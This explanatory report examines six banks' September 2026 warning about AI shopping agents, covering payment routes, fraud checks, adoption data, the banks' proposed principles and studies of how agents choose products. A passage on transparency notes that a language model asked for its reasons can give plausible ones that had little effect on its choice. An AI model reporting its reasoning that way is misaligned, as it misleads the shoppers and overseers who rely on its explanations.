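# The six banks' September 2026 warning about AI shopping agents

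## How AI shopping agents choose and pay

An AI shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, chooses and sometimes pays for goods on a person's instructions. Agentic commerce is the industry's term for buying and selling in which such an agent carries out some or all of the buyer's steps. If someone asks ChatGPT or Meta's agent Muse for headphones, the agent may return a list of links, or it may order a pair and give a delivery date.

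On 22 September 2026 six banks published a joint paper, "Building Trust in Agentic Commerce". They were Bank of America and Capital One in the United States, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, New Zealand's ASB Bank, the Dutch bank ING and Britain's NatWest. The banks warned that shopping through AI agents could bring more scams, fraud and privacy breaches. Two of the risks in Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) concern payment. Agents may ask customers for card details and enter them directly into websites, and they may steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. Both risks arise late in a purchase, when several companies handle the order and each knows only part of it.

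### One pair of headphones

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy wireless noise-cancelling headphones for no more than $200. At this stage only the shopper and the company that runs the agent know about the request. The company may also have a record of what the shopper told the agent in earlier conversations.

The agent then searches. It can read shop pages much as a person would, or draw on product data that merchants send to the AI company. When OpenAI launched buying inside ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported that merchants who wanted a recommendation had to give the system structured, detailed product data. Gaps in that data lead to purchasing mistakes. In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, points to back orders that merchants record differently and to inconsistent thresholds for free shipping.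 A $189 pair with $15 postage costs $204, and an agent that reads only the price field may buy it anyway.

An AI shopping agent chooses a product and then a shop that stocks it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said at the 2025 launch that ChatGPT ranked products purely on relevance. To choose among merchants with the same product, it considered availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether the merchant had switched on OpenAI's own checkout, a factor unrelated to the product. The agent shows the shopper its choice and perhaps a few alternatives. Merchants don't see the comparison and learn that a customer exists only when a visit or an order arrives.

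At checkout the merchant receives the name of the item, the buyer's name, a delivery address, a means of payment, and technical traces of the browser or program that placed the order. It does not receive the buyer's instruction to the agent, so if the agent has picked a wired pair by mistake, the order looks normal.

Paying by card brings in three more parties. The acquirer, the company that accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf, sends a request to the card network. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries payments between banks and sets the rules for them. It passes the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, which decides within seconds whether to approve it. The issuer sees the card number, the amount, the merchant's name and line of business, and some security data. It usually does not see that the goods are headphones or what the shopper asked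 for. American Express is unusual because, as American Banker notes, it is issuer, network and acquirer at once.

The merchant ships the parcel, the money reaches the merchant's side, usually within days, and the charge appears on the shopper's statement. Most purchases end there. But the parcel may contain the wrong model or never arrive, or the shopper may insist that nobody told the agent to buy anything. If the merchant refuses a refund, the shopper can ask the issuer for a chargeback, which reverses a disputed card payment by taking the money back from the merchant's side. The merchant can contest the chargeback with an order record or a courier's proof of delivery.

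Those records were designed for purchases that customers make themselves. When an agent makes the purchase, the shopper's original instruction would settle many disputes, but only the shopper and the AI company have it. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), written for Nordic merchants, splits the question of who placed an order into three: which agent this is, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to do this. A mandate, a signed digital record of what the shopper allowed, is one attempt to answer the third. How much a chargeback right protects the shopper depends on the payment method and the country's law.

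### Four ways to pay

The headphones can change hands in the same way while the payment takes one of four quite different routes.

| Route | Who holds the card or account details | Who confirms the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant's own checkout | The shopper, and the merchant or its payment company | The shopper, on the merchant's page |
| Card details typed into a website | The agent's operator, then the merchant or its payment company | The agent, unless its operator makes it ask first |
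| A payment token for the agent | The issuer and the network or wallet provider; the agent has only the token | The shopper, purchase by purchase or through limits set beforehand |
| Bank transfer or stablecoin | The shopper's bank, or whoever controls the stablecoin wallet | The shopper, or the agent within a permission the shopper gave |

In the first and most familiar route, the agent finds the headphones and hands the shopper over to the shop. According to OpenAI, merchants on Shopify, which supplies software for online stores, take the order in a browser window inside the ChatGPT app, while Walmart's shoppers move into a Walmart environment linked to their account, loyalty scheme and payment method. The agent has influenced the choice, but the payment is an ordinary online payment, and the AI company need not handle card numbers.

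On the second route, the agent fills in the shop's forms itself. The shopper gives card details to the agent's operator or types them into the conversation, and the agent copies them into the payment page. This method is commercially appealing because it works at almost any shop, with no agreement between the shop and the AI company. It also leaves a full card number, which can be used elsewhere, in one more place. The issuer still approves or declines the charge, but the request can look just like one from a person who typed the number at home.

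Agents that work through shops' own pages became the main kind between September and November 2026. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that these pages carried 15% of agent orders across Forter's network of merchants in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. Muse, which Meta launched between those weeks, shops this way, as does xAI's Grok. The remaining 20% of agent orders in the November week went through commerce protocols, shared technical formats that let a shop hand its checkout to the agent. Forter's split describes how an order reaches the shop and does not separate full card numbers from substitutes that an agent enters in the same boxes, so the 80% figure does not measure how often agents handle real card details.

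The substitute for the card number is a payment token, which works only under set conditions, such as with one merchant or one agent. A thief who copies the token from the headphone order should be unable to use it anywhere else. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) describes Visa's version, in which the token is tied to one authorised agent and the network checks each purchase against the shopper's rules, such as a $100 limit on a pair of shoes. American Express offers similar controls.

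OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires more of the shopper's attention. The user adds a card once and then approves each purchase without re-entering the details, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that the user approves with Face ID. A standing limit that stops a $900 mistake can still let a $190 one through. The Face ID check gives the shopper a chance to catch the $190 mistake too, provided they read the screen.

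The fourth route, by bank transfer or stablecoin, bypasses the card networks. With a bank transfer, the shopper's bank sends money directly to the merchant, typically after the shopper approves the payment in the bank's own app. A stablecoin is a digital coin that its maker aims to keep worth a fixed sum, usually one dollar, and whoever has the cryptographic key can spend it. That may be the shopper, a company that keeps the wallet for the shopper, or the agent's own software. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has opened its accounts to agents and wants to be their users' "trading and spending account", as quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* Payments on this route involve no card issuer and can't be disputed through a card chargeback.

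### What software hides from a fraud check

Merchants and issuers have long looked for fraud by checking whether the customer has used the device before, how they type, and what they looked at before paying. A card's owner tends to compare a few pairs of headphones and type a home address without hesitation, while a thief with a list of stolen numbers may paste in the details and go straight to the most expensive item. The web is built on the assumption that its user is a person "reading a screen at human speed", according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026).

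An agent removes much of the difference. Its browser may run on a server shared by thousands of customers, so the device isn't tied to any one of them. The agent fills in forms the same way for everyone, and it goes directly to the product because somebody told it to.

Some invented numbers show the size of the loss. If one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an unfamiliar device appears in 90% of fraudulent orders and 10% of honest ones, then roughly one in 110 orders from unfamiliar devices is fraudulent, and a shop has good reason to look at those first. If agents place all the orders from the same unfamiliar servers, every order is flagged. The fraud rate among flagged orders is then back to one in 1,000, and the check no longer helps the shop tell fraudulent orders from honest ones.

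Shops' fraud checks can block legitimate agents and miss criminals who use them. Legitimate agents resemble the bots that shops try to keep out, and Forter tells merchants that blanket challenges to automated browsers will turn away paying customers. A criminal who puts a stolen card into a popular agent has the same unremarkable profile as its other users. Forter sells fraud screening, so it has an interest in shops replacing their old rules, but OpenAI makes the same point even though it is inconvenient for the company. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI asks websites to avoid blocking agents by accident and says that risk systems need to recognise legitimate purchases by agents.

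Some checks still work. The issuer still knows what the card is usually used for, how large the amount is and whether the merchant has a bad record, and the merchant still has the delivery address. If the agent runs on the shopper's own laptop, some of the device evidence remains too. The industry wants to add labels to agent purchases. Lobo writes that Visa gives these purchases their own identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. Labels help only where agents use them, and an opinion article in American Banker argues that the industry is building payment acceptance faster than ways to verify agents. It compares this with the early years of online card payments, when shops began accepting cards remotely well before they knew how to stop the resulting fraud.

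### How far agent shopping had come by late 2026

OpenAI tried early to move the whole purchase into a chatbot but retreated within six months. Its Instant Checkout, launched in the United States in September 2025, let users pay without leaving ChatGPT. It started with Etsy, and OpenAI promised that Shopify merchants would follow. Few shops joined, and Shopify's president told investors on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. On 24 March, OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT would focus on helping people find products and that merchants could use their own checkouts. OpenAI said the first version had lacked the flexibility it wanted.

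Shoppers had been lukewarm too. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart found the conversion rate for purchases completed inside ChatGPT was three times lower than for those that sent the shopper to its website. In *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, the market research firm Forrester reports a March 2026 survey of adults in the US, the UK and Canada who regularly use AI answer engines. Completing a purchase was what they used these engines for least. Grealish blamed a lack of trust and messy product data. The Walmart comparison is the most telling evidence here because it concerns what people did when presented with an offer.

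TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the March announcement, with the merchant processing the payment. That may be why Forter could still attribute 18% of agent orders in the last full week of November to ChatGPT through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the format OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. In June 2026 Visa agreed to supply OpenAI's agents with tokens. ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, with American Express and Mastercard also taking part. The new design changes what the agent pays with but keeps the shop's existing checkout. The wallet opened only to US subscribers of the expensive Pro plan, through OpenAI's dots agents.

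In the last week of November, Muse placed about half of the agent orders on Forter's network. Grok placed 19%, and Google, which had its own protocol, placed 2%.

The card networks had also begun processing payments by AI agents. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions across Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 issuers and merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers. He also reports Mastercard's statement that all its European issuers can now take part in its own scheme, Agent Pay, and that Danske Bank and Mastercard completed a first Danish payment by an AI agent. American Express counted "thousands" of agent payments in tests. These announcements show that the technology works, but the number of banks that are ready gives little indication of how many customers have bought anything.

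Figures for customers' use of AI agents depend heavily on what is counted. The British department store group John Lewis said in September that searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. Its managing director for department stores called the growth "exponential" and said it was spread across all age groups. Young reports the figure in *UK's John Lewis looks to harness AI agent shopping in 'difficult economy'*, along with the retailer's plans to make more video and influencer content for AI systems to pick up. The eightfold rise is in how people find John Lewis's goods, and the company gave no figure for purchases by agents.

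US referral data are consistent with this. On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% from the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe counts people who click on a link, so a person made each visit. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. Some of that gap is probably because people who have already discussed the options with a chatbot are closer to buying.

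Surveys show that more people use AI to shop than trust it to pay. The consultancy Bain found that 59% of US consumers used AI for product research, up from 36% in March 2025. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

Agents completed few purchases, but estimates of their share vary. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, agents made less than 1% of transactions, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the share at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value, and attributes both figures to Forter. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%,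 which is about 25 times lower than the 0.4% figure.

Huxiu's two shares are also hard to reconcile. Forter's average agent order in the season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so agents should have a larger share of the money than of the orders. The shares may come from different sets of transactions. Either way, they support only a rough estimate that agents placed well under one order in a hundred.

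Forter saw 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 season, but Huxiu points out that a tiny starting base, new products and wider detection all inflate such growth figures.

Before the holidays, the software company Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global online spending during that week, or about 21%. That figure can include sales where AI only recommended the product. Forrester, cited by Bain, forecasts that agentic commerce itself will account for as much as a fifth of US online retail by 2030. Reaching a fifth would require a fiftyfold increase from Huxiu's share of transactions in about four years, or more than a thousandfold increase from Manic's.

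## What the six banks said on 22 September 2026

The banks' paper warns about AI shopping agents and sets out five principles for the companies that build them. It has no legal force. Reuters reported on the day of publication that the banks plan to discuss a series of proposals with policymakers. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) links to the document on NatWest's website.

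The six signers belong to five banking groups, because Commonwealth Bank of Australia owns ASB. All of them issue cards, so they already approve or decline payments that agents make. Capital One also owns the Discover card network, which it bought in 2025. No AI company or retailer signed, and neither did Visa or Mastercard.

A card issuer can decline payments from an agent it distrusts, but only if it can recognise them, which is hard when the agent types in an ordinary card number. This limits what the banks can do alone and helps explain why they want a rule requiring AI companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a purchase.

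### The risks the banks named

"Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," the banks wrote, according to Reuters. They added that people fear an agent will "buy the wrong thing or spend too much", or lose their money to scams, and that people don't know whom to turn to afterwards. The Russian technology site iXBT.com (2026), drawing on a Mashable report, lists some risks that Reuters' shorter account omits, such as criminals who pose as agents or shops.

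| Risk | Invented example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or excessive purchases | The agent orders a wired pair of headphones, or passes the $200 limit once the shop adds postage | Reuters |
| Scams | The agent pays a shop that never meant to send anything | Reuters |
| Compromised or impostor agents | A criminal takes over the shopper's agent, or offers a fake one that collects card numbers | iXBT.com |
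| Compromised or impostor merchants | A copy of a well-known electronics shop takes the order | iXBT.com |
| Card details typed into websites | The agent asks for the full card number and enters it at a shop the customer has never heard of | Reuters |
| Steering towards weaker protection | The agent pays in stablecoins, and the shopper has no chargeback right | Reuters |
| Unclear responsibility | The AI company and the shop blame each other for the wired pair | Reuters, iXBT.com |
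| More disputes for merchants | The shop faces a chargeback although it sent exactly what the agent ordered | iXBT.com |
| Privacy breaches | Someone obtains the shopper's conversations with the agent, along with a home address | Reuters |

Some of these risks exist even when no crime is involved. An agent can pay a real shop, with a secure payment token and the shopper's full consent, and still buy poor headphones at a high price. Better payment security would not prevent that, though it would help against stolen card numbers and impostor agents, where banks have the most experience.

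*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the American law firm Goodwin, warns that merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties and that their payment processors may drop them. Suppose a shop has 1,000 card orders and five disputes a month. If agents place only 50 of those orders, but customers dispute one in ten of them, the shop has five more disputes and its dispute rate doubles, even though it may have done nothing wrong in any of the new cases.

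### What is documented and what is forecast

Most of the warning forecasts what agents could do, and the press also described these risks as possibilities. Two days after publication, Revell (2026) told Fox Business readers that the tools could expose card details in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, while Ofonagoro (2026) covered the paper for a cybersecurity audience in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*.

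The banks did make some claims about the present. They said customers were enthusiastic about the potential of agentic commerce but unsure whether they would be protected, and that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. The customers' doubts are believable, since few adults trust AI to handle transactions. But Reuters gives no sample size or survey question for the banks' findings. People are also often unsure of rights they already have, so customers' uncertainty doesn't show that protection is missing.

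AI agents also already make some payments by typing card details into websites, which is one of the established ways for them to pay. According to iXBT.com, the banks complained that some unscrupulous AI providers already mishandle payment details. The existence of the practice does not show how much money customers have lost through it.

Neither Reuters nor iXBT.com reports any loss figures from the paper. Comparing losses per $1,000 of agent purchases with those for ordinary online shopping would test the warning. The banks would have struggled to produce the agent figure in September 2026, because agents placed so few orders and a bank might learn that an agent was involved only when a customer mentioned it in a dispute.

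The lack of separate figures for fraud and disputes on agent purchases is weak evidence about whether agents are safe or dangerous. The disclosure rule the banks propose would let issuers collect those figures.

### The five principles

iXBT.com lists the principles as transparency, security, privacy and data protection, consumer choice, and interoperability. Reuters describes several of the proposals behind them. Neither goes into how an AI company would comply, but the headphone purchase gives a fair idea of the work involved.

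On transparency, the banks want disclosure when an agent is involved in a transaction and more openness about how agents make decisions. Disclosure is simpler, since the AI company would label the order in a form that the shop's and issuer's systems can read. Explaining an agent's decisions is harder. In 2025, a shopper could not have guessed from a list of headphones that ChatGPT's choice of shop depended partly on whether the shop used OpenAI's own checkout.

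An AI company could publish such factors and tell the shopper which ones determined a particular purchase. Asking the agent for its reasons is easier but less reliable, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little effect on its choice.

On security, iXBT.com reports that the banks want AI companies to follow payment-processing standards. The best-known standard for cards is PCI DSS, which the card networks impose on businesses that handle card numbers. It bars shops from keeping a card's security code after the issuer approves the payment. But if a shopper types a card number and code into a chat, the agent's operator may store both for months. An operator that followed the standard would have to find and delete the code or stop taking card details in conversation, though payment tokens mostly avoid the problem.

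Privacy covers more than card numbers. The agent may know that the shopper can spend $200, is buying for a sick relative and needs the parcel by Friday. A shop that learned the spending limit could raise a $170 price to $195. Reuters mentions only "safeguards to protect customer data" and does not specify what they would be. Strict safeguards would require the AI company to share only the data needed for the order and keep purchase records out of its advertising business. The advertising restriction would be a real sacrifice for Google and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from ads.

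The banks say that consumers and merchants should both be free to choose which AI shopping services they use, but their choices can conflict. For example, Amazon announced that it was blocking Meta's agent Muse at about the time the banks' paper came out, so customers who chose Muse could not use it on Amazon. Reuters does not report whose choice the banks would put first, and the case for regulation depends heavily on the answer.

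With interoperability, a ChatGPT user could pay with a NatWest card at a shop that had adopted Google's protocol. A shop that supports only one company's protocol may miss customers who use another's. AI companies would have to agree on a common protocol or build connections between their own, and a company whose protocol is already popular has the least reason to do so.

The banks joined a call that others had already made. Four days earlier, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, called for open standards that would let a shop or bank verify cryptographically that a person had authorised an agent, and within what limits. Because his proposal deals with consent, it would do little for a shopper whose agent had permission to buy but chose badly.

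### A record from instruction to outcome

The banks' most concrete demand is an audit trail. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they want every AI shopping transaction to have a record of the customer's instruction, the permission that came with it, and the events before and after the payment.

For the headphones, the instruction would be "wireless, noise-cancelling, no more than $200". The authority might be permission for the agent to make one purchase with one card without asking again. The rest of the record would cover the product page the agent read, the price it accepted, the payment, the delivery and any refund.

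If a wired pair arrives, the agent made the mistake if the product page described it as wired, and the shop did if the page listed a wireless pair. A charge of $204 would also suggest the agent was at fault, unless the shop added postage after the agent had agreed to a price. At present, the bank handling the dispute would have the charge and the shop's paperwork, but only the customer's word for what they had told the agent to do.

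The party that made the mistake may not be the one that pays for it. The AI company's terms may leave the user responsible for the agent's errors, and a chargeback can't recover money from an AI company that isn't the merchant.

The audit trail is also in tension with the privacy principle. A full record would show the issuer the customer's own words, and people tell agents things they would not tell a bank, such as that they need a pregnancy test before the weekend. The record could stay sealed unless the customer disputes the payment, but someone would still have to keep it. The AI company is the obvious candidate, yet it would then be holding the evidence against its own agent. Signed mandates are one attempt to deal with that problem.

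### The banks' own interest

When someone pays by card, the merchant's bank pays the card issuer a fee called interchange. The European Union and Britain cap this fee at 0.3% for consumer credit cards, which is 57 cents on a $189 pair of headphones. The United States has no such cap on credit cards, and a rate of around 2% would earn the issuer about $3.80. If the agent pays in stablecoins, the issuer earns no interchange. Bank of America and Capital One therefore have more interchange to lose on such a sale than ING or NatWest.

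A bank risks losing more than the fee, because it also wants customers to choose its card and an agent may make that choice instead. Coinbase would like to take the banks' place. Bain has published advice on how card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out of agentic commerce. It expects shoppers first to approve payments themselves inside a chat, then to let agents buy for them, and eventually to have agents deal with other agents. With each step, customers pick a card less often.

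Several of the principles suit the banks. A rule against steering customers to payment methods with weaker protections would put stablecoins at a disadvantage. Interoperability would keep any one AI company from deciding which banks' cards its agent accepts, and disclosure would give card issuers information they now lack. None of the proposals Reuters lists commits the banks to do anything for customers, such as refunding someone whose agent bought the wrong thing.

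Issuers would also like to steer customers towards particular payment methods. Bain describes one that is working with its partner retailers on AI checkouts that emphasise the benefits of their cobranded credit cards, which carry a retailer's name alongside the bank's. If an AI company has to explain why its agent favours a payment method, the same should apply when a bank has arranged the preference, even though a cobranded card may well be a good deal for the customer.

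Critics can also say that the banks were late in publishing their paper on 22 September 2026. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol was about a year old by then. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that in August the stablecoin technology firm Rain and about two dozen other companies formed a group to standardise how agents obtain authorisation. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that by 17 September Visa and Mastercard had both released products for managing the risks of AI agents and were working on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore.

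Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, noted in American Banker the day after publication that financial technology and payment companies were already moving ahead. The criticism is partly fair, but it overlooks that Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes run on cards that banks issue, so banks were already taking part in the work before they made joint demands. The principles are also far from a technical standard, since a term like "consumer choice" needs years of argument before engineers can build software to it.

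The banks' best answer is that they deal with the consequences when a card payment goes wrong. The customer calls the bank, whichever company made the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, describes banks as "trusted stewards of consumer payments and dispute resolution". A trade group can be expected to praise its members, but the part about dispute resolution is accurate. Banks run the dispute departments, and AI companies have nothing comparable for card payments.

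Banks and shops also want to avoid a repeat, with AI agents, of the fraud that followed the arrival of online card payments. According to an opinion article in American Banker, that fraud cost the industry billions and took years to contain. The industry eventually added 3D Secure, in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm an online purchase.

The claim that banks pay for the losses is weaker. Goodwin explains that an American card issuer must credit the customer's account after a reasonable investigation, but that the merchant bears the loss in practice. If the headphones never arrive, the bank pays for the investigation and returns $189 to the customer, then recovers it from the merchant's side. British banks carry more of the cost when the payment is a bank transfer. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making domestic transfers, up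 to £85,000 a claim. An agent that pays a fake shop by transfer could be expensive for NatWest.

The banks have a commercial interest in this issue, which is a good reason to check their claims one by one. Their claim about weaker payment methods is sound, since a stablecoin payment lacks a card chargeback. Because they handle disputes, they have a strong case for helping decide what evidence an agent's purchase leaves behind, but they have no particular authority on whether an agent recommended the right headphones. Their proposals on competition deserve the same scrutiny as those of any other company with market share to protect.

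### Responses up to December 2026

Reuters names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies promoting chatbots for shopping, but its report includes no comment from any of them. Over the following weeks, what AI companies did only partly matched what the banks wanted. The approval step in ChatGPT Wallet fits the banks' concerns about security and overspending. But the banks had also asked for agent orders to be recognisable, and agents that work through shops' own pages, whose orders shops and issuers can find hard to recognise, came to place most of the agent orders on Forter's network.

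Merchants share some of the banks' worries and have others of their own. In research by NatWest, merchants saw new ways to reach customers but feared losing direct relationships with them, having to compete on price alone, and paying for another layer of intermediaries. NatWest sells payment services to merchants, so it has a stake in how they feel about newcomers. An audit trail would help a shop contest an unfair chargeback, but it wouldn't help a shop that has lost direct contact with its customers to ChatGPT.

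The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a survey of 100 online retailers that predates the banks' paper, found that only 41% were highly confident about the rules on liability, and 58% reported that agents were already buying from them. Retailers have few reliable ways to detect an agent, so the 58% is closer to an impression than a count. But those who believe they are serving agents and don't know who pays for mistakes have good reason to want clearer rules.

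Consumer advocates raised the question of agents' loyalty before the banks did. In *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports asks how anyone can know that an agent chooses what is best for the consumer when another option may be more lucrative for the agent. It observes that engineers can write identity and consent into a protocol, but that an agent's duty to act in the consumer's interest is much harder to define. The banks raise the same doubt. Their audit trail would record what the agent did, but someone would still have to judge whether it served the customer.

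Royal Bank of Canada has taken a harder line than the six banks. In October it decided to block outside personal AI agents from its online banking because of fraud risks, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The ban covers access to accounts, not card payments at shops. But the bank itself is still restricting the choice of customers who want, for example, an agent to check their balance before they buy headphones.

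Much of policymakers' work is deciding how old rules apply to AI agents. In a white paper, the Consumer Bankers Association notes that the US Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were as new as agentic commerce is now, and calls the Act's application to agents uncertain. The paper grew out of a symposium of banks, technology companies, merchants, consumer advocates and policymakers.

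The Emerging Payments Association Asia, an industry body, opened a 12-month programme at the Singapore FinTech Festival in November, according to *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (Bacudo, 2026). The programme will draft policy advice on how agents that pay for consumers and businesses should operate. It covers Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, South Korea and Australia, the home market of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It is due to end in late 2027, after at least one more Christmas shopping season.

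## Whether an agent buys in the shopper's interest

The banks wrote that consumers are unsure whether AI will act in their interests. To test whether that doubt is justified, researchers have given agents shopping tasks, mostly in simulated shops, and recorded their choices.

### What shoppers say

NatWest, one of the six banks, had done its own research. Its paper *Agentic Payments and the Rise of Delegated Commerce* draws on 1,009 survey responses from the first half of 2026, a smaller survey from 2025, and hour-long interviews with 25 consumers and 15 merchants in Britain. When asked how they wanted AI to help with a range of financial tasks, 66% of survey respondents wanted it to research the options and make recommendations, while 12% wanted it to decide and act for them.

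Those tasks were things like budgeting and finding a better savings account, so the 12% doesn't measure how many people would let an agent buy headphones. The interviews are more relevant to the banks' claim. Consumers were open to product recommendations if the options seemed relevant and complete and were "not obviously biased", a test that wouldn't catch a bias shoppers can't see.

NatWest gives no percentages for merchants, and 15 interviews are too few to support any. Many merchants worried about competing on price alone. They were also unsure how much they would have to invest to sell through agents, or how they would know whether the investment had paid off.

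Ecommpay, a payments company, surveyed about 1,750 consumers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Italy. Albu (2026) reports in the trade publication The Paypers that nearly 39% thought AI companies should be responsible for losses from fraud, while almost 24% chose banks and payment providers. Half would not trust an agent with their card details, and 44% would limit its spending to €100 or less.

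Two sources describe the survey's 13.9% figure differently. Albu writes that it is the share of people who would trust an agent to complete a purchase on their behalf. IT Brief UK's *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (2026) reports it as the share who wanted an agent to complete purchases with their approval. Someone could easily refuse to let an agent buy alone but accept one that asks first, as ChatGPT Wallet does.

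The results of other surveys depend just as much on the question and who answers it. Checkout.com, another payments company, found that 41% of Britons trust no organisation to run an AI shopping agent, compared with 27% globally, according to InternetRetailing's *Trust gap slows UK take-up of AI shopping agents*. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* reports that 49% of people already interested in using AI would delegate both routine and large purchases.

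NatWest, Ecommpay and Checkout.com each paid for their own research, and all three sell payment services. They benefit if the research shows that shoppers want a trusted payment company involved, and Ecommpay's report makes that argument in its title. The Mills Review was carried out for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which doesn't sell payment services. Its survey of 5,026 UK adults found that 20% would use AI that acts autonomously in financial services, according to KPMG's *bringing customers with you*. The reluctance therefore looks real, even if the payment companies have reasons to emphasise it.

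But these survey answers are mostly predictions about a product that few respondents had used. People who say they would refuse to use an agent may still accept one when it could save them an hour. They also have little way of knowing whether an agent buys in their interest, so their answers, whether trusting or fearful, are weak evidence of how it behaves.

### What agents choose when nobody pays them

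In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and sent AI agents to buy everyday goods there. They moved products around the page and varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They ran nearly 4,000 trials with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI companies have since replaced all three with newer models, so the exact numbers are out of date.

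The table shows what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise have bought 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop labels it "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The shop labels it "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Its rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents preferred cheaper products and were roughly as sensitive to price as human shoppers. But they gave great weight to small differences in ratings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 could charge about 25% more without losing sales. With GPT-4.1, the figure was 67%. This may reassure merchants who fear that agents will choose on price alone, but a shopper might not want to pay $40 more for headphones with 4.5 stars than for a pair with 4.4.

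A product's position on the page also affected whether agents bought it, although position doesn't indicate quality. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a 17% increase. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect.

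The agents' bias against sponsored products is only partly reassuring, because advertisers usually get a better place on the page along with the "Sponsored" label, and the better place could help a product far more than the label hurts it. The study's estimates imply that the label reduced a product's chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 about as much as a 9% price rise would.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examined a market in which agents also deal with other agents. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The researchers measured the value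 of what customers bought, minus what they paid.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them the three best matches. When agents got 100 search results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found.

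The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. The customer loses nothing if the later offers are no better, but if the second shop to reply has the same headphones for less, the agent may already have bought them from the first.

Nobody had paid these agents to favour a seller. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives, and better models can reduce mistakes.

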